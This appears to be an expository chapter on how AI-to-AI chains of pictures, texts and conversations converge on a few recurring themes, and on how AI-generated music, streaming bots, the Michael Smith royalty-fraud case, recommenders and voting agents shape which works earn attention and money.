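In an AI-to-AI chain, each model makes a new work from the previous one, unlike an AI judge, which only scores a work. For example, one program makes a picture, another describes it, and the first makes a new picture from the description. The works in the chain can become much less varied even though nobody retrains the models. The models stay as capable as they were at the start, and a fresh prompt brings back their full range.

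### Why the starting point stops mattering

If each model sees only the latest work, the chain is a Markov process, a series of random steps whose probabilities depend only on the current state. Suppose that the pictures in a chain fall into three groups: lighthouses, cities at night, and unusual scenes such as a couple waltzing on a ferry. One pass consists of a caption and a new picture. These made-up probabilities apply to every pass:

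| Current picture | Next is a lighthouse | Next is a city | Next is unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| City at night | 6% | 92% | 2% |
| Unusual scene | 30% | 20% | 50% |

Half of the unusual scenes turn into something common at each pass, but only 2% of the common pictures turn into something unusual. In the long run, as many pictures must enter a group as leave it. If $u$ is the long-run share of unusual scenes, then

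$$0.5\,u = 0.02\,(1-u), \qquad u = \frac{0.02}{0.52} \approx 4\%$$

The same reasoning gives 43% lighthouses and 53% cities. In general, the long-run shares $\pi$ are the solution of $\pi = \pi P$, where $P$ is the table of probabilities. The starting picture matters less with every pass:

| Starting picture | Lighthouse / city / unusual after 5 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 66% / 30% / 4% | 45% / 51% / 4% |
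| City at night | 24% / 72% / 4% | 42% / 54% / 4% |
| Unusual scene | 50% / 43% / 6% | 44% / 52% / 4% |

Only the shares settle. A city stays a city for 12.5 passes on average and then becomes something else, usually a lighthouse.

The starting picture stops affecting later ones only if pictures in every group can change into pictures from another group. If lighthouses and cities never changed into anything else, 60% of chains that started with unusual scenes would end up showing lighthouses and 40% would end up showing cities, but a chain that started with a city would always show a city.

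### Pictures into captions and back

Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) discusses an experiment of this kind by Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau, which the journal *Patterns* published in December 2025. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a prompt, LLaVA, a model that describes images, described the picture, and the description became the next prompt. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) gives one of the starting prompts, in which someone alone in nature finds an eight-page book in a forgotten language.

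The team ran 700 chains of 100 steps at seven temperature settings. The pictures converged on about 12 motifs, such as stormy lighthouses, cities at night and grand interiors, whatever the prompt or temperature. Other image generators and captioning models produced similar convergence. In runs of 1,000 steps, the pictures still settled after about 100 steps. They kept changing after that but mostly stayed within the familiar motifs, much as the pictures in the three-group example keep moving between lighthouses and cities.

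Hintze's team sees the result as a general feature of systems that translate between pictures and words, because it didn't depend on one pair of models. A short caption leaves out most of a picture, and the generator has to fill the gaps, usually with something common in its training data. LLaVA might describe an accordionist on a ferry as "a musician on a boat at night". The next picture might show a guitarist, leaving no accordion for later captions to describe. Adding randomness does little to prevent this, because most random changes to a rare scene make it more ordinary.

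The count of 12 motifs depends on how finely the researchers sorted the pictures, since "cities at night" could be one motif or several. But the original subjects disappeared however the motifs are counted.

### Fifty rewrites of the same text

A language model can keep most of a text or very little of it, depending on its instructions. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested how much the instructions matter when copies of a model pass a text along. They started with 20 human-written texts, including news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments. They told a model to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. Another copy of the model then received only the output, with the same instruction, and so on for 50 passes. They used six models and ran each combination of text, instruction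 and model five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.

One text was a furious comment from a Vietnam veteran to someone who had sneered at his combat experience. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the writer was still ending a friendship over remarks about Vietnam, but more politely. The "inspired by" chain ended in an essay on authentic relationships, and the "continue" chain in a tribute to a dear friend who had died.

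The researchers measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Positivity changed little under rephrasing but rose in the looser tasks. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini tended to lengthen them. Reading difficulty could barely change in a single pass but change greatly over many, so testing only single outputs would have missed the effect.

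To estimate where each property was heading, the team fitted a straight line that predicts its value after 50 passes, $y_{50}$, from its value in the original text, $y_0$:

$$y_{50} = a + s\,y_0, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{a}{1-s}, \qquad \text{strength} = 1-|s|$$

The position is the value the chain would eventually approach, and the strength measures how little the original value still matters after 50 passes. Suppose $a$ is 0.6 and $s$ is 0.2 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 would reach 0.5 after 50 passes and 0.7 after 100, approaching 0.75.

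The pull was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. These tasks differ in more than the freedom they give a model, so Perez and colleagues also asked one model, Llama 3 8B, to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Greater freedom strengthened the pull on every property except length. A higher temperature also strengthened it when the model was rephrasing a text or taking inspiration from it. A writer who asks for light edits should therefore expect less drift than one who asks for a fresh version each time.

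Strength does not measure loss of variety. If the final lengths were random and unrelated to the original lengths, the strength would be 1 even though the texts varied widely. The toxicity scores did become more similar, but most people would welcome that change. None of the four measures covers plot, imagery or style, so the experiment provides less evidence about creative variety than its examples suggest.

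### Neural resonance in image loops

In 1969 the composer Alvin Lucier recorded himself speaking, played the tape aloud and recorded it again in the same room. He repeated this until his words dissolved into the room's resonant tones. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (Vats, Crandall and Goree, 2026) uses his piece, *I Am Sitting in a Room*, as an analogy for image loops. A room carries some frequencies better than others. If each round reduces a tone's strength relative to the room's best frequency by 10%, after 50 rounds the tone has $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of its original relative strength.

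Vats and his co-authors use the term "neural resonance" for loops in which only a few kinds of variation survive, whatever the starting images. They give two conditions for it. The loop must be ergodic, meaning it settles into the same long-run distribution from any start, as the three-group example does. It must also contract, so differences between images shrink in most directions.

One experiment used diffusion models that were trained once and then left unchanged. A classifier reduced each image to a list of features, the diffusion model made a new image from those features, and the process repeated. Handwritten digits lost fine detail over 250 rounds but stayed recognisable for many of those rounds. Photographs of cats, terriers, insects, monkeys and wading birds did worse. After 50 rounds, the images still loosely resembled the right category, but the objects in them had become tangled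 together.

The researchers estimated how many independent directions the images varied in, using the participation ratio:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance in one direction. The ratio is 10 if the images vary equally in ten directions and 1 if they vary in only one. The ratio fell in both loops, so the variation was concentrated in fewer directions. But the spread within each category grew, so the images weren't becoming copies of one another.

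A loop without randomness behaved differently. The team ran CycleGAN, which turns pictures of horses into pictures of zebras and back, for 200 rounds. The pictures settled into patterns of texture and stripes, but the pattern depended on the starting picture, as in a Markov chain that cannot leave certain groups of states once it enters them.

For diffusion models, Vats and colleagues argue that the starting image must eventually stop mattering, because the noise added during sampling gives every image some chance of turning into any other. That chance could be so small that the starting image still matters after 50 or even 50,000 passes. The contraction was found in experiments on small image sets and doesn't follow from the argument about noise.

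### Recurring themes in conversation

Conversations between models can also become repetitive. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, connected two models from different developers, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B. Both were base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions or chat. Each read only the other's latest output and added up to 50 tokens. The researchers started 50 conversations with sentences from novels, news articles and other sources, and ran each for 25 turns. In 35, the models fell into repetition. One conversation began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended in a list of local places the speaker liked to visit, such as the pharmacy and the auto parts store. The other 15 avoided such loops, but some jumped suddenly to computer code or lists of numbers.

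Modern chat models have recurring habits, even when they don't repeat themselves word for word. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, numerical representations of the text showed that the conversations ended in a distinct region. This also happened when the models weren't assigned sides. Claude 4.5 Haiku tended to comment on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 stayed argumentative.

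When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated its own copy. The influence was often one-sided. Claude Haiku moved little and drew its partners into talking about the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano moved a long way towards whichever model it debated. Most pairs kept some of their differences, and one pair ended up slightly further apart.

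Ko and Geiping also describe a more dramatic case from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. In at least 90% of conversations between two copies, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to an exchange of symbols with hardly any words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. The writer Scott Alexander has suggested that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. In work by Wang and colleagues that Ko and Geiping cite, repeated paraphrasing instead settled into a cycle between two versions of a text.

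### Chains of people converge too

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett used chains of people to study how memories and stories change as they pass from person to person. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* that later chains have produced structured languages, musical structure and ways of naming colours that resemble those of real cultures. In a standard mathematical model, each person combines what they receive with what they already expect. After enough passes, the output reflects only those expectations.

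Convergence alone doesn't show that machines are less creative than people. It also matters what a chain converges on and how strongly each step pulls it there. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Glickman and Sharot in which an AI system learned from people's slightly biased judgements and increased the bias from 53% to 65%. New participants who worked with the system then drifted from 50% to 61%. An equivalent chain of people didn't amplify the bias. The system had to be trained on the judgements, so the result isn't direct evidence about chains of models that aren't retrained along the way.

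People can also steer machines towards familiar work. Youngblood and colleagues report that users of Artbreeder, a website for remixing AI images, preferred to build on simpler, less novel pictures. Across 130,882 lines of remixes, the images drifted towards a limited set of themes.

### Adding what the chains lack

In Hintze's and Perez's chains, the models had access only to the latest work, with no critic, no new material and no goal beyond their instructions. Artists have critics, new material and goals of their own, and they can return to older work, as when a novelist rereads a book from a century ago. Some experiments supply part of what these chains lacked.

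Memory doesn't seem to be enough to keep models' output varied. Ko and Geiping's models could read the whole debate and still settled into their usual habits. Li and colleagues passed stories through six stages (a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision) and asked every contributor to make the story as creative as possible, but the AI stories still didn't vary much. The researchers measured diversity as one minus the average similarity in meaning between stories written for the same prompt. Across the drafts and revisions, it averaged 0.19 when GPT-4 Turbo did everything and 0.53 when people did. Readers nevertheless rated the AI stories as more creative, at 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35 for the human stories.

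The AI stories were already alike in the first draft, so the chain itself didn't cause their similarity. They became slightly more varied during revision, apparently because the model changed the wording while keeping the plot. The human stories were much more varied at first and became somewhat less so in revision.

Li's team then gave people one role in chains that were otherwise all AI:

| Human role | Diversity of the final stories |
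|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Drafting | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Human reviewers added almost no variety, because the AI revisers mostly ignored their advice. Human plans made the stories much more varied, and later AI stages removed only a little of that variety. These stories were rated about as creative as the all-AI ones. Human revisers added the most variety, but their stories had the lowest average rating of the four groups, 4.54. They had an advantage over the planners, since they worked on each story twice and no AI rewrote it afterwards.

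Mixing people and AI throughout a chain can also help keep stories varied. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged contributors in a five-by-five grid. In each of 25 rounds, each contributor chose a neighbour's story and developed it further. Every story descended from one about a man called John, whose cat was playing with his lost key. John soon disappeared from GPT-4o's stories, which shifted towards cosmic themes, while people kept John, the cat and the key. The AI-only stories were the most varied at first but became more alike, and by the end the mixed group's stories were the most varied.

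These results seem to contradict Li's, where AI stories were less varied from the start. But Shiiku's contributors all began with the same story, so people who stayed close to it scored low on diversity. Shiiku's team also compared words, while Li's compared meanings. And each single-type group had 625 contributions, exactly enough to fill one grid for 25 rounds, so the differences between groups may reflect chance variation in a single run of each.

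Using different models helps less reliably. A second model may change where a chain settles without stopping it from settling. Youngblood and colleagues report a partial benefit from combining GPT and Claude in one network. When Perez's team alternated Mistral and Llama models, the mixed chains often, but not always, settled between the two models' usual endpoints. Maiti and colleagues also used two different models, and most of their conversations still ended in repetition.

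New material has a more predictable effect. In the three-group example, suppose someone replaces one picture in ten with a new unusual scene. The long-run share of unusual scenes then satisfies

$$u = 0.1 + 0.9\,\big[0.02\,(1-u) + 0.5\,u\big]$$

which gives about 21%, compared with 4% in the closed chain. The models are just as strongly drawn to lighthouses and cities as before, but new scenes arrive faster than the chain can make them ordinary.

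None of these experiments passed songs between music generators. With short prompts like those in the study of synthetic-song detection, "Night Ferry" could stay a waltz indefinitely but would probably lose its accordion in the first pass. Someone who listened to every tenth version could ask for the accordion back, but the next prompt would omit it again.

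## Bots, recommenders and AI agents as audiences

A streaming service can count a play even if software started it and nobody is listening. Software can also move a song up a ranking, recommend it alongside other songs or vote for it on a forum. These programs form a machine audience that affects which works earn money or attention.

### Half the uploads, few of the plays

Since January 2025, Deezer, a French streaming service, has counted the AI-generated tracks it receives. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) gives the early shares, MusicRadar's *Daily deliveries keep increasing* (2026) covers April 2026, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives the June figures.

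| Date | AI share of daily uploads | AI tracks a day |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 10% | Not given |
| April 2025 | 18% | About 18,000 |
| April 2026 | 44% | 75,000 |
| June 2026 | Over 50% at the peak | About 90,000 |

These figures imply that other uploads grew only a little, from about 82,000 a day in April 2025 to between 90,000 and 95,000 a year later. AI tracks have mostly added to human releases rather than replacing them.

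Deezer detects AI tracks by the usually inaudible artifacts that generators leave in the audio. Deezer says its detector is 99.8% accurate, missing about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flagging fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At those rates, on a day with 90,000 of each, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones.

Fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1 to 3% of plays on Deezer. In 2025 the company judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue. Deezer doesn't explain how it recognises a fraudulent play. If the 2025 rates still hold, genuine plays of AI tracks could make up as little as 0.15 to 0.45% of all listening. The same rates imply that at most about a third of fraudulent plays go to AI tracks, so bots mostly play other music.

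The 85% figure counts plays, not tracks or uploaders, so it doesn't establish Deezer's conclusion that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud. One person with a large bot network can produce more plays than thousands of hobbyists. The low share of listening is also an unreliable measure of taste, because Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. By October 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million tracks (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

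AI music still reaches many people. The *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57% of people have fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users think they have none.

### How bot plays turn into royalties

Most streaming services put a share of their revenue into a pot and divide it according to plays. If the pot holds $P$ euros, people play songs $g$ times and bots play them $b$ times, the bots' owner receives

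$$P\times\frac{b}{g+b}$$

Suppose one month's pot is 1 million euros and people play songs 100 million times, so each play is worth one cent. A fraudster then adds 1 million bot plays, spread over 10,000 tracks. The bots' share is 1/101 of the pot, or about 9,900 euros. Each track gets 100 bot plays and earns about 99 cents from them.

That money comes from everyone else. A musician with a million genuine plays would have earned 10,000 euros and now earns about 9,900. A musician is unlikely to notice a 1% loss, and no single track has enough plays to look suspicious.

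This method needs a great many songs, and a generator can supply them cheaply. The songs don't need to attract listeners.

### The Michael Smith case

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran such a scheme from 2017 to 2024. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes how it worked. Smith bought email accounts in bulk, used them to open accounts on services including Spotify and Apple Music, and ran those accounts on rented cloud computers, where small programs played his songs continuously. He used debit cards in false names to pay for family plans, which cost less per user.

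In October 2017 he emailed himself a calculation. He had 52 cloud accounts with 20 bots each, or 1,040 bots, and each bot could play about 636 songs a day. That made 661,440 plays a day. At half a cent per play, he expected about \$3,307 a day and \$1.2 million a year.

At Smith's rate, the million monthly plays in the earlier example would take 53 bot accounts. If each subscription cost 10 euros, the fraudster would spend 530 euros to collect 9,900 euros. An ordinary subscriber pays the same fee but plays far fewer songs, so they have much less influence on where the money goes.

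Smith did not have enough songs. He first used a music publicist's catalogue and later tried selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough. In October 2018 he wrote to two associates that "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". That year he began working with the head of an AI music company, who agreed to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month. The supplier called the songs "instant music". The files were named with random letters and numbers, and Smith gave them titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artists such as Calm Knuckles.

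By June 2019 the songs had 88 million plays and were bringing in about \$110,000 a month. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports 80.9 million bot plays in one month of 2023, a daily rate about four times what Smith had calculated in 2017.

Better generators helped him because, according to the indictment, they made the services less likely to detect the fraud. His supplier wrote in 2020 that the songs were 10 to 20 times better and could now include vocals. The bots would play any song, however dull, but the songs had to pass for ordinary music if an employee or a detector checked them.

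Companies had noticed early on. A distributor warned Smith about one song in March 2018 and in October said it planned to remove his releases. He was able to continue for years by spreading the plays more thinly and issuing repeated denials.

Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On 6 October Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026), followed by two years of supervised release (Cowen, *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison*, 2026). The indictment alleged more than \$10 million in fraudulent royalties, but Smith agreed to forfeit \$8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*.

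Prosecutors had asked for nearly four years. Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had little effect on artists or songwriters (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*). That is hard to accept, because royalties come from a shared pot and the money paid for bot plays would otherwise have gone to someone else.

### What happens to AI songs on Spotify

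Most people who upload AI music probably don't run thousands of bots, so their songs have to find listeners some other way. Wu, Passananti and colleagues studied how these songs fare on Spotify, the largest streaming service, in *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (2026). They use "slop" to mean low-quality work that people mass-produce with AI, usually for money.

The University of Chicago team started from a published collection of Spotify's track information, without the audio. After removing duplicates and adding a second collection of their own, they had 185.6 million tracks, of which 53 million came out in 2024 or later. Spotify doesn't label AI music, so the researchers looked up the newer tracks on Deezer, where they found 40.7 million, and used its labels. Most of the newer tracks they couldn't find came from countries where Deezer isn't available.

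In January 2024, AI tracks made up less than 1% of weekly releases. In the week of 3 November 2025, the team counted 202,046 AI tracks, 238,646 human ones and 60,022 that it couldn't classify. By then, AI tracks made up 5.1% of the whole catalogue.

About 93% of the AI tracks had negligible plays between January and May 2026. (Spotify doesn't publish exact counts below 1,000, the number of plays a track needs within 12 months to earn royalties.) But about two-thirds of human tracks also had negligible plays, so obscurity alone doesn't distinguish AI music. The difference is much greater among popular songs.

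| Plays, January to May 2026 | AI tracks | Human tracks | Human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 4.7% | 10.5% | About 2 times |
| At least 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10 times |
| At least 10 million | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 100 times |

Listeners also seem less likely to follow an AI artist after a success. The median number of daily plays for songs released after a musician's first top hit was 16 times that of earlier songs for human musicians, and 5 times for AI musicians. Marketing, concerts and existing fan bases could explain part of this gap, as could the songs themselves.

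By October 2025, the 2.7% of AI artists who release 30 or more tracks a month were releasing more than all other AI artists combined. One AI artist had uploaded over 60,000 tracks. AI musicians also cover more genres than human musicians, and the most varied 1% each cover more than 12. Wu and colleagues see this as a "spray and pray" strategy, trying everything in the hope of a hit.

The strategy can be profitable because each song costs only about two cents to generate and distribute. A \$100 annual subscription to a generator gives about 6,000 songs, and a distributor will deliver them all for \$26 or less. The team estimates that a song with 6,000 plays a month earns roughly \$200 a year, so one such song would cover the cost of all 6,000.

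In the latest month the team examined, 254 high-volume artists had 1,772 songs at that level, while 2,196 other AI artists had 6,703. The high-volume artists released more than half the tracks but had only about a fifth of the hits, and most earned nothing.

The study estimates that AI music earned about 0.3% of Spotify's royalties over the five months, or \$13.4 million. That is an average of \$1.40 for each of about 9.5 million AI tracks, around 70 times the cost of making and distributing one. The average doesn't predict what any one uploader will earn, because a few songs earned most of the money, but it explains why people keep uploading even though more than nine songs in ten go nearly unheard.

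Some of the hits may have had few human listeners. The team suspects that bots inflated the play counts of certain high-volume artists, whose earnings had no obvious explanation, but couldn't test this because Spotify's public play counts don't distinguish people from undetected bots.

Mass uploading may keep some rare styles in the catalogue, even if hardly anyone hears them. At two cents a song, an uploader can afford to try accordion waltzes that no record label would pay for. If a developer then trained a model on the catalogue without weighting songs by popularity, the model would learn from those waltzes as well as the hits.

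### Eleven distributors and 88 test songs

Musicians usually can't upload directly to Spotify or Apple Music, so they go through a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to the services and collects the royalties. In late 2025, Wu's team invented artists and sent eight AI songs to each of 11 distributors to test whether they would stop AI music. Each set contained two songs from Suno, two from Udio and four from open models.

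Five of the 11 distributors said at the time that they didn't accept AI music, but four of those five approved every song. In total, 73 of the 88 songs got through. Two companies rejected the other 15, saying only that the songs didn't meet their requirements. Only Amuse and Landr, which both allow AI music, identified some of the songs they received as AI-made.

The streaming services then accepted nearly everything they received. Landr didn't send six songs to Deezer because it had identified them as AI-made and wrongly assumed that Deezer wouldn't take them, so at first Deezer seemed to have refused them.

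TuneCore was one of the companies that prohibited AI music but approved all eight songs. Suno is adding TuneCore's recordings to its licensed training data. A developer could not have told from their labels that the songs were AI-generated.

### Making bots and mass uploads unprofitable

Better detection would help, but uploaders can disguise AI-generated songs. Wu and colleagues made 20 songs with Suno and altered them by compressing the file, shifting the pitch, adding reverb or passing the audio through another neural network. They sent Deezer five songs altered in each way, and its detector missed all 20. Only the pitch shift was audible. Deezer's 99.8% accuracy therefore doesn't extend to disguised songs.

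The researchers then trained an open version of the detector on altered songs. Its accuracy against those four tricks rose to 95%, while its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 98%. A new trick could still defeat it. Deezer told the team it had found little evidence of uploaders trying to fool its detector, but uploaders may have more reason to try as more services label or exclude AI music.

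Prices may be harder to evade. Soundrop, one of the 11 distributors, charges \$4.99 per track. At that price, 6,000 songs would cost almost \$30,000 to distribute instead of \$26, while a musician who releases one song a month would pay about \$60 a year. Wu's team also suggests raising the price for frequent uploaders or limiting how many tracks an artist can release. Uploaders could get around a limit by opening more accounts, unless distributors also checked their identities. Only 3 of the 18 distributors on the researchers' initial list required identity checks.

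Spotify's threshold of 1,000 plays hinders fraud that spreads bot plays thinly across many tracks. In the earlier example, each of the 10,000 tracks received 100 plays in a month and would earn nothing at first. The fraudster could concentrate the plays on fewer tracks, which would make the fraud easier to spot, or keep the bots running for ten months until each track reached 1,000 plays.

Deezer removes fraudulent plays from its royalty calculation. In July 2026 it announced that it would also delete AI tracks that fraudsters use and AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months. The second rule clears out abandoned uploads, but a bot owner could easily get around it, since one of Smith's bots could have played 6,000 songs once each in under ten days.

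A service could also divide each subscriber's fee only among the songs that subscriber played. Then 53 paid bot accounts could never earn back more than their own fees. Someone could still profit from bots if their plays led a recommender to show the songs to real people, or if the bots used stolen accounts.

### Why a ranker's preferences matter more

A streaming bot plays whatever songs its owner lists. A recommender or search system ranks works, so it can favor those with a particular feature.

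The difference shows up in what an uploader earns. Let $v$ be the payment per play, $h(x)$ the plays that song $x$ gets from people who find it unaided, $b$ the number of bot plays the uploader buys, and $m(x)$ the extra plays that a recommender brings. The income from the song is

$$v\,[\,h(x)+b+m(x)\,]$$

When the uploader compares a waltz with a ballad, $b$ is the same for both and cancels out. Bots make it worth uploading more songs, but they give no reason to prefer one kind. The term $m(x)$ doesn't cancel, so if the recommender favours ballads, uploaders have a reason to make them even if listeners like both kinds equally.

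A recommender's small biases can grow when it learns from plays that its own recommendations produced. Suppose it shows each song in proportion to the previous week's plays, but a slight bias gives ballads 5% more exposure each week than their plays justify. After a year, a ballad that started with as many plays as a waltz would have nearly 13 times as many ($1.05^{52}$). Real recommenders also try new songs and adapt to individual listeners, which would slow this growth.

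Bots can still influence $m(x)$ if a recommender counts their plays as interest. For example, if bots play "Night Ferry" alongside a famous ballad, the recommender may treat the two songs as similar. To prevent this, a service has to remove fraudulent plays from the recommender's data as well as from royalty calculations.

### Spotify's links between AI songs

Wu's team collected 3.5 billion of Spotify's recommendation links, each leading from one track to another that Spotify suggested after it. They kept the largest group of tracks, 33.5 million in all, in which a listener could reach any track from any other by following links.

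AI tracks made up only 1.2% of this group, compared with 5.1% of the catalogue. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that listeners prefer human music. Part of the gap comes from age, because AI tracks are new and recommenders have less data on new songs. Among tracks released since the start of 2024, the AI share was about 6% in the group and 18% in the catalogue, based on the study's totals, so AI tracks were still under-represented by a factor of three.

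The pattern changes for someone already listening to an AI song. About 84% of human tracks linked to no AI tracks, but 93% of AI tracks linked to at least one other. On average, nearly 40% of an AI track's links went to other AI tracks, more than 30 times their share of the tracks studied. AI tracks still linked disproportionately to each other after the researchers removed links between songs by the same artist, and they also ruled out shared genre as the main explanation.

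This could happen without any preference for AI music as such. Spotify's recommender uses how songs sound and who listens to them, and many AI songs come from the same few generators. People who like one AI song may also play others, and bots that play several in a row would produce similar listening data. The links can't show which of these causes matters most.

Listeners can leave the cluster, since about 60% of the links from AI tracks lead back to human music. A listener who started with an AI song and followed links at random would have about a 6% chance of getting three more AI songs in a row. But a listener who already had a taste for AI music would get more of it.

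Deezer breaks these links by excluding detected AI tracks from recommendations. In October 2026 it also announced a setting, due before the end of the year, that will let users leave AI music out of their searches. Excluding tracks from recommendations removes the recommender's influence on AI-made songs, good or bad, and gives uploaders more reason to disguise them. The setting leaves the choice to listeners but depends on the same detector.

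### Search systems that may prefer machine-made work

Search engines have a similar problem with text and pictures. Researchers call it "source bias" when a ranker places AI-made documents above equally relevant human-made ones. This is plausible in search systems that use language models, because AI judges often rate predictable text higher, and a ranker built on a similar model could do the same.

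Even a mild bias would matter on a web where about 24% of pages contain AI text. Suppose a search system chose its top result at random, with chances that depend on each page's score in the way the reward formula describes. If AI pages were equally relevant but scored 0.4 points higher, they would win the top place in

$$\frac{0.24\,e^{0.4}}{0.24\,e^{0.4}+0.76}\approx 32\%$$

of searches. With a lead of one point, the share would be 46%. Publishers would then have a reason to run human articles through a language model before posting them, even if readers saw no improvement.

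However, a search engine that gives weight to links will tend to show a smaller share of AI text than the web contains, because AI text is less common on widely linked websites. The overall bias depends on how the engine combines links, wording and user behavior, and could differ between searches for a hospital and for a poem.

Image searches can favour a particular look as well as a particular origin. If a stock library ranked its images with a model trained on ratings from a few thousand people, contributors would soon learn which lighting and colours reached the first page. Those using a generator could adapt hundreds of pictures in an afternoon, whereas a photographer might have to reshoot them.

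A company can test its ranker for bias toward AI writing by having a person and a model each write a version of the same pages, using the same facts. If the ranker puts the AI version first more often than readers choose it, the difference measures the bias. The company can then retrain the ranker on readers' choices or lower the weight of the part that causes the bias. Clicks are a poor substitute for careful choices, because people click more on whatever the ranker puts first.

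### Agents that read, vote and reply

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a series of actions, such as reading a forum, voting on posts and writing replies. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, is meant for agents to use while people watch. But people set up the agents, give them goals or personalities, and can tell them what to post.

An agent can act like a streaming bot or like a critic. If its owner tells it to vote for the song "Night Ferry", the vote reflects only the owner's wishes. If the owner tells it to vote for the songs it considers most original, the result depends on the model's own habits. A post or vote alone doesn't show which of these happened.

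An experiment could separate the influence of owners' instructions on agents' votes from that of the model's own preferences. A researcher would give the same instructions to agents built on different models, then give different instructions to agents built on the same model, and compare how the votes changed in each case. Some agents would have to vote without seeing the others' votes, since agents may copy a popular choice.

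Large vote totals, like panels of similar AI judges, can contain very little independent opinion because the votes are correlated. If every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.6, the votes of 1,000 agents are worth fewer than two independent votes. Even at a correlation of 0.1, they are worth only about ten. Agents that share a model or an owner are likely to have strongly correlated votes.

Agents write replies as well as scoring posts. A poem that agents like may attract imitations, and those imitations may attract more votes. If a developer later collects the forum's posts as training data, the agents' preferences will have shaped both the poems and how often each style appears, even if no person ever enjoyed the poems.

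A forum can limit AI agents' influence on its rankings by tying each agent to a verified owner and capping the votes per owner. It can also display agents' votes separately and rank works by people's votes alone. These measures would not stop a person from asking a chatbot which poem to vote for.

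## What gives AI systems and their makers a reason to please people

Someone who uses bots to play their own AI-generated songs can earn royalties even if no person would sit through them, but songs that depend on paying listeners have to be worth hearing. How hard people try to make AI songs good therefore depends partly on where the money comes from. Royalties and subscriptions go to the people and companies behind a generator, and affect the model only if someone changes how it is trained or used.

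### The company, the training and the model

More than 2 million people pay for Suno subscriptions, which gives the company a reason to please them. A company's accounts, contracts and product decisions are the best evidence of its incentives, especially when two of its aims conflict. If Suno kept a feature that increased listening time but led more subscribers to cancel, it would seem to value listening time more than subscriptions.

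Training rewards something narrower than pleasing people, such as predicting the next token or raising a reward model's score. A company that wants happy subscribers may train its generator on a score that measures their happiness poorly. The training code, the data and the raters' instructions show what the training rewarded. An experiment can test how that reward affects the output, for example by retraining the model on different people's ratings and comparing the results.

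Neither kind of evidence shows that the model has a goal of its own. A song generator turns a prompt into audio and usually receives no information about how listeners reacted. Its training is enough to explain why people like its songs. A goal would be more plausible in an AI agent that sought people's approval in unfamiliar situations, found new ways to get it when the usual ones failed, and kept doing so even when this lowered the score it was trained on.

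### Five ties to human taste

Human ratings bring taste directly into training. When a developer replaces the raters with an AI judge, the generator learns the judge's preferences instead.

Paying users can cancel, but programs seem to have sent some of the prompts that Casini and colleagues collected from Suno and Udio. Those prompts named the person each song was dedicated to, so an outside service was probably making personalised songs. If listeners complained, the service would have a reason to switch generators. But if its script always kept the first version of a song, the developer would learn nothing from it about which version people preferred.

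Listeners can skip a song, and readers can put down a book. Because a bot that plays a fixed list never skips, its plays contain no information about quality. A recommender favours some songs over others, which gives uploaders a reason to offer songs of the kind it favours.

Platform rules can strengthen or weaken the reward for pleasing people. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) describes how the rules differ between services. Apple Music will require suppliers to declare any track with a material part made by generative AI, and will label it "Made With AI". Spotify plans to label AI artists and keep them out of its recommendations. Keeping them out protects human musicians, but an AI artist then gains less from making a song people love. If software enforces such a rule, uploaders have a reason to fool the detector as well as to please listeners.

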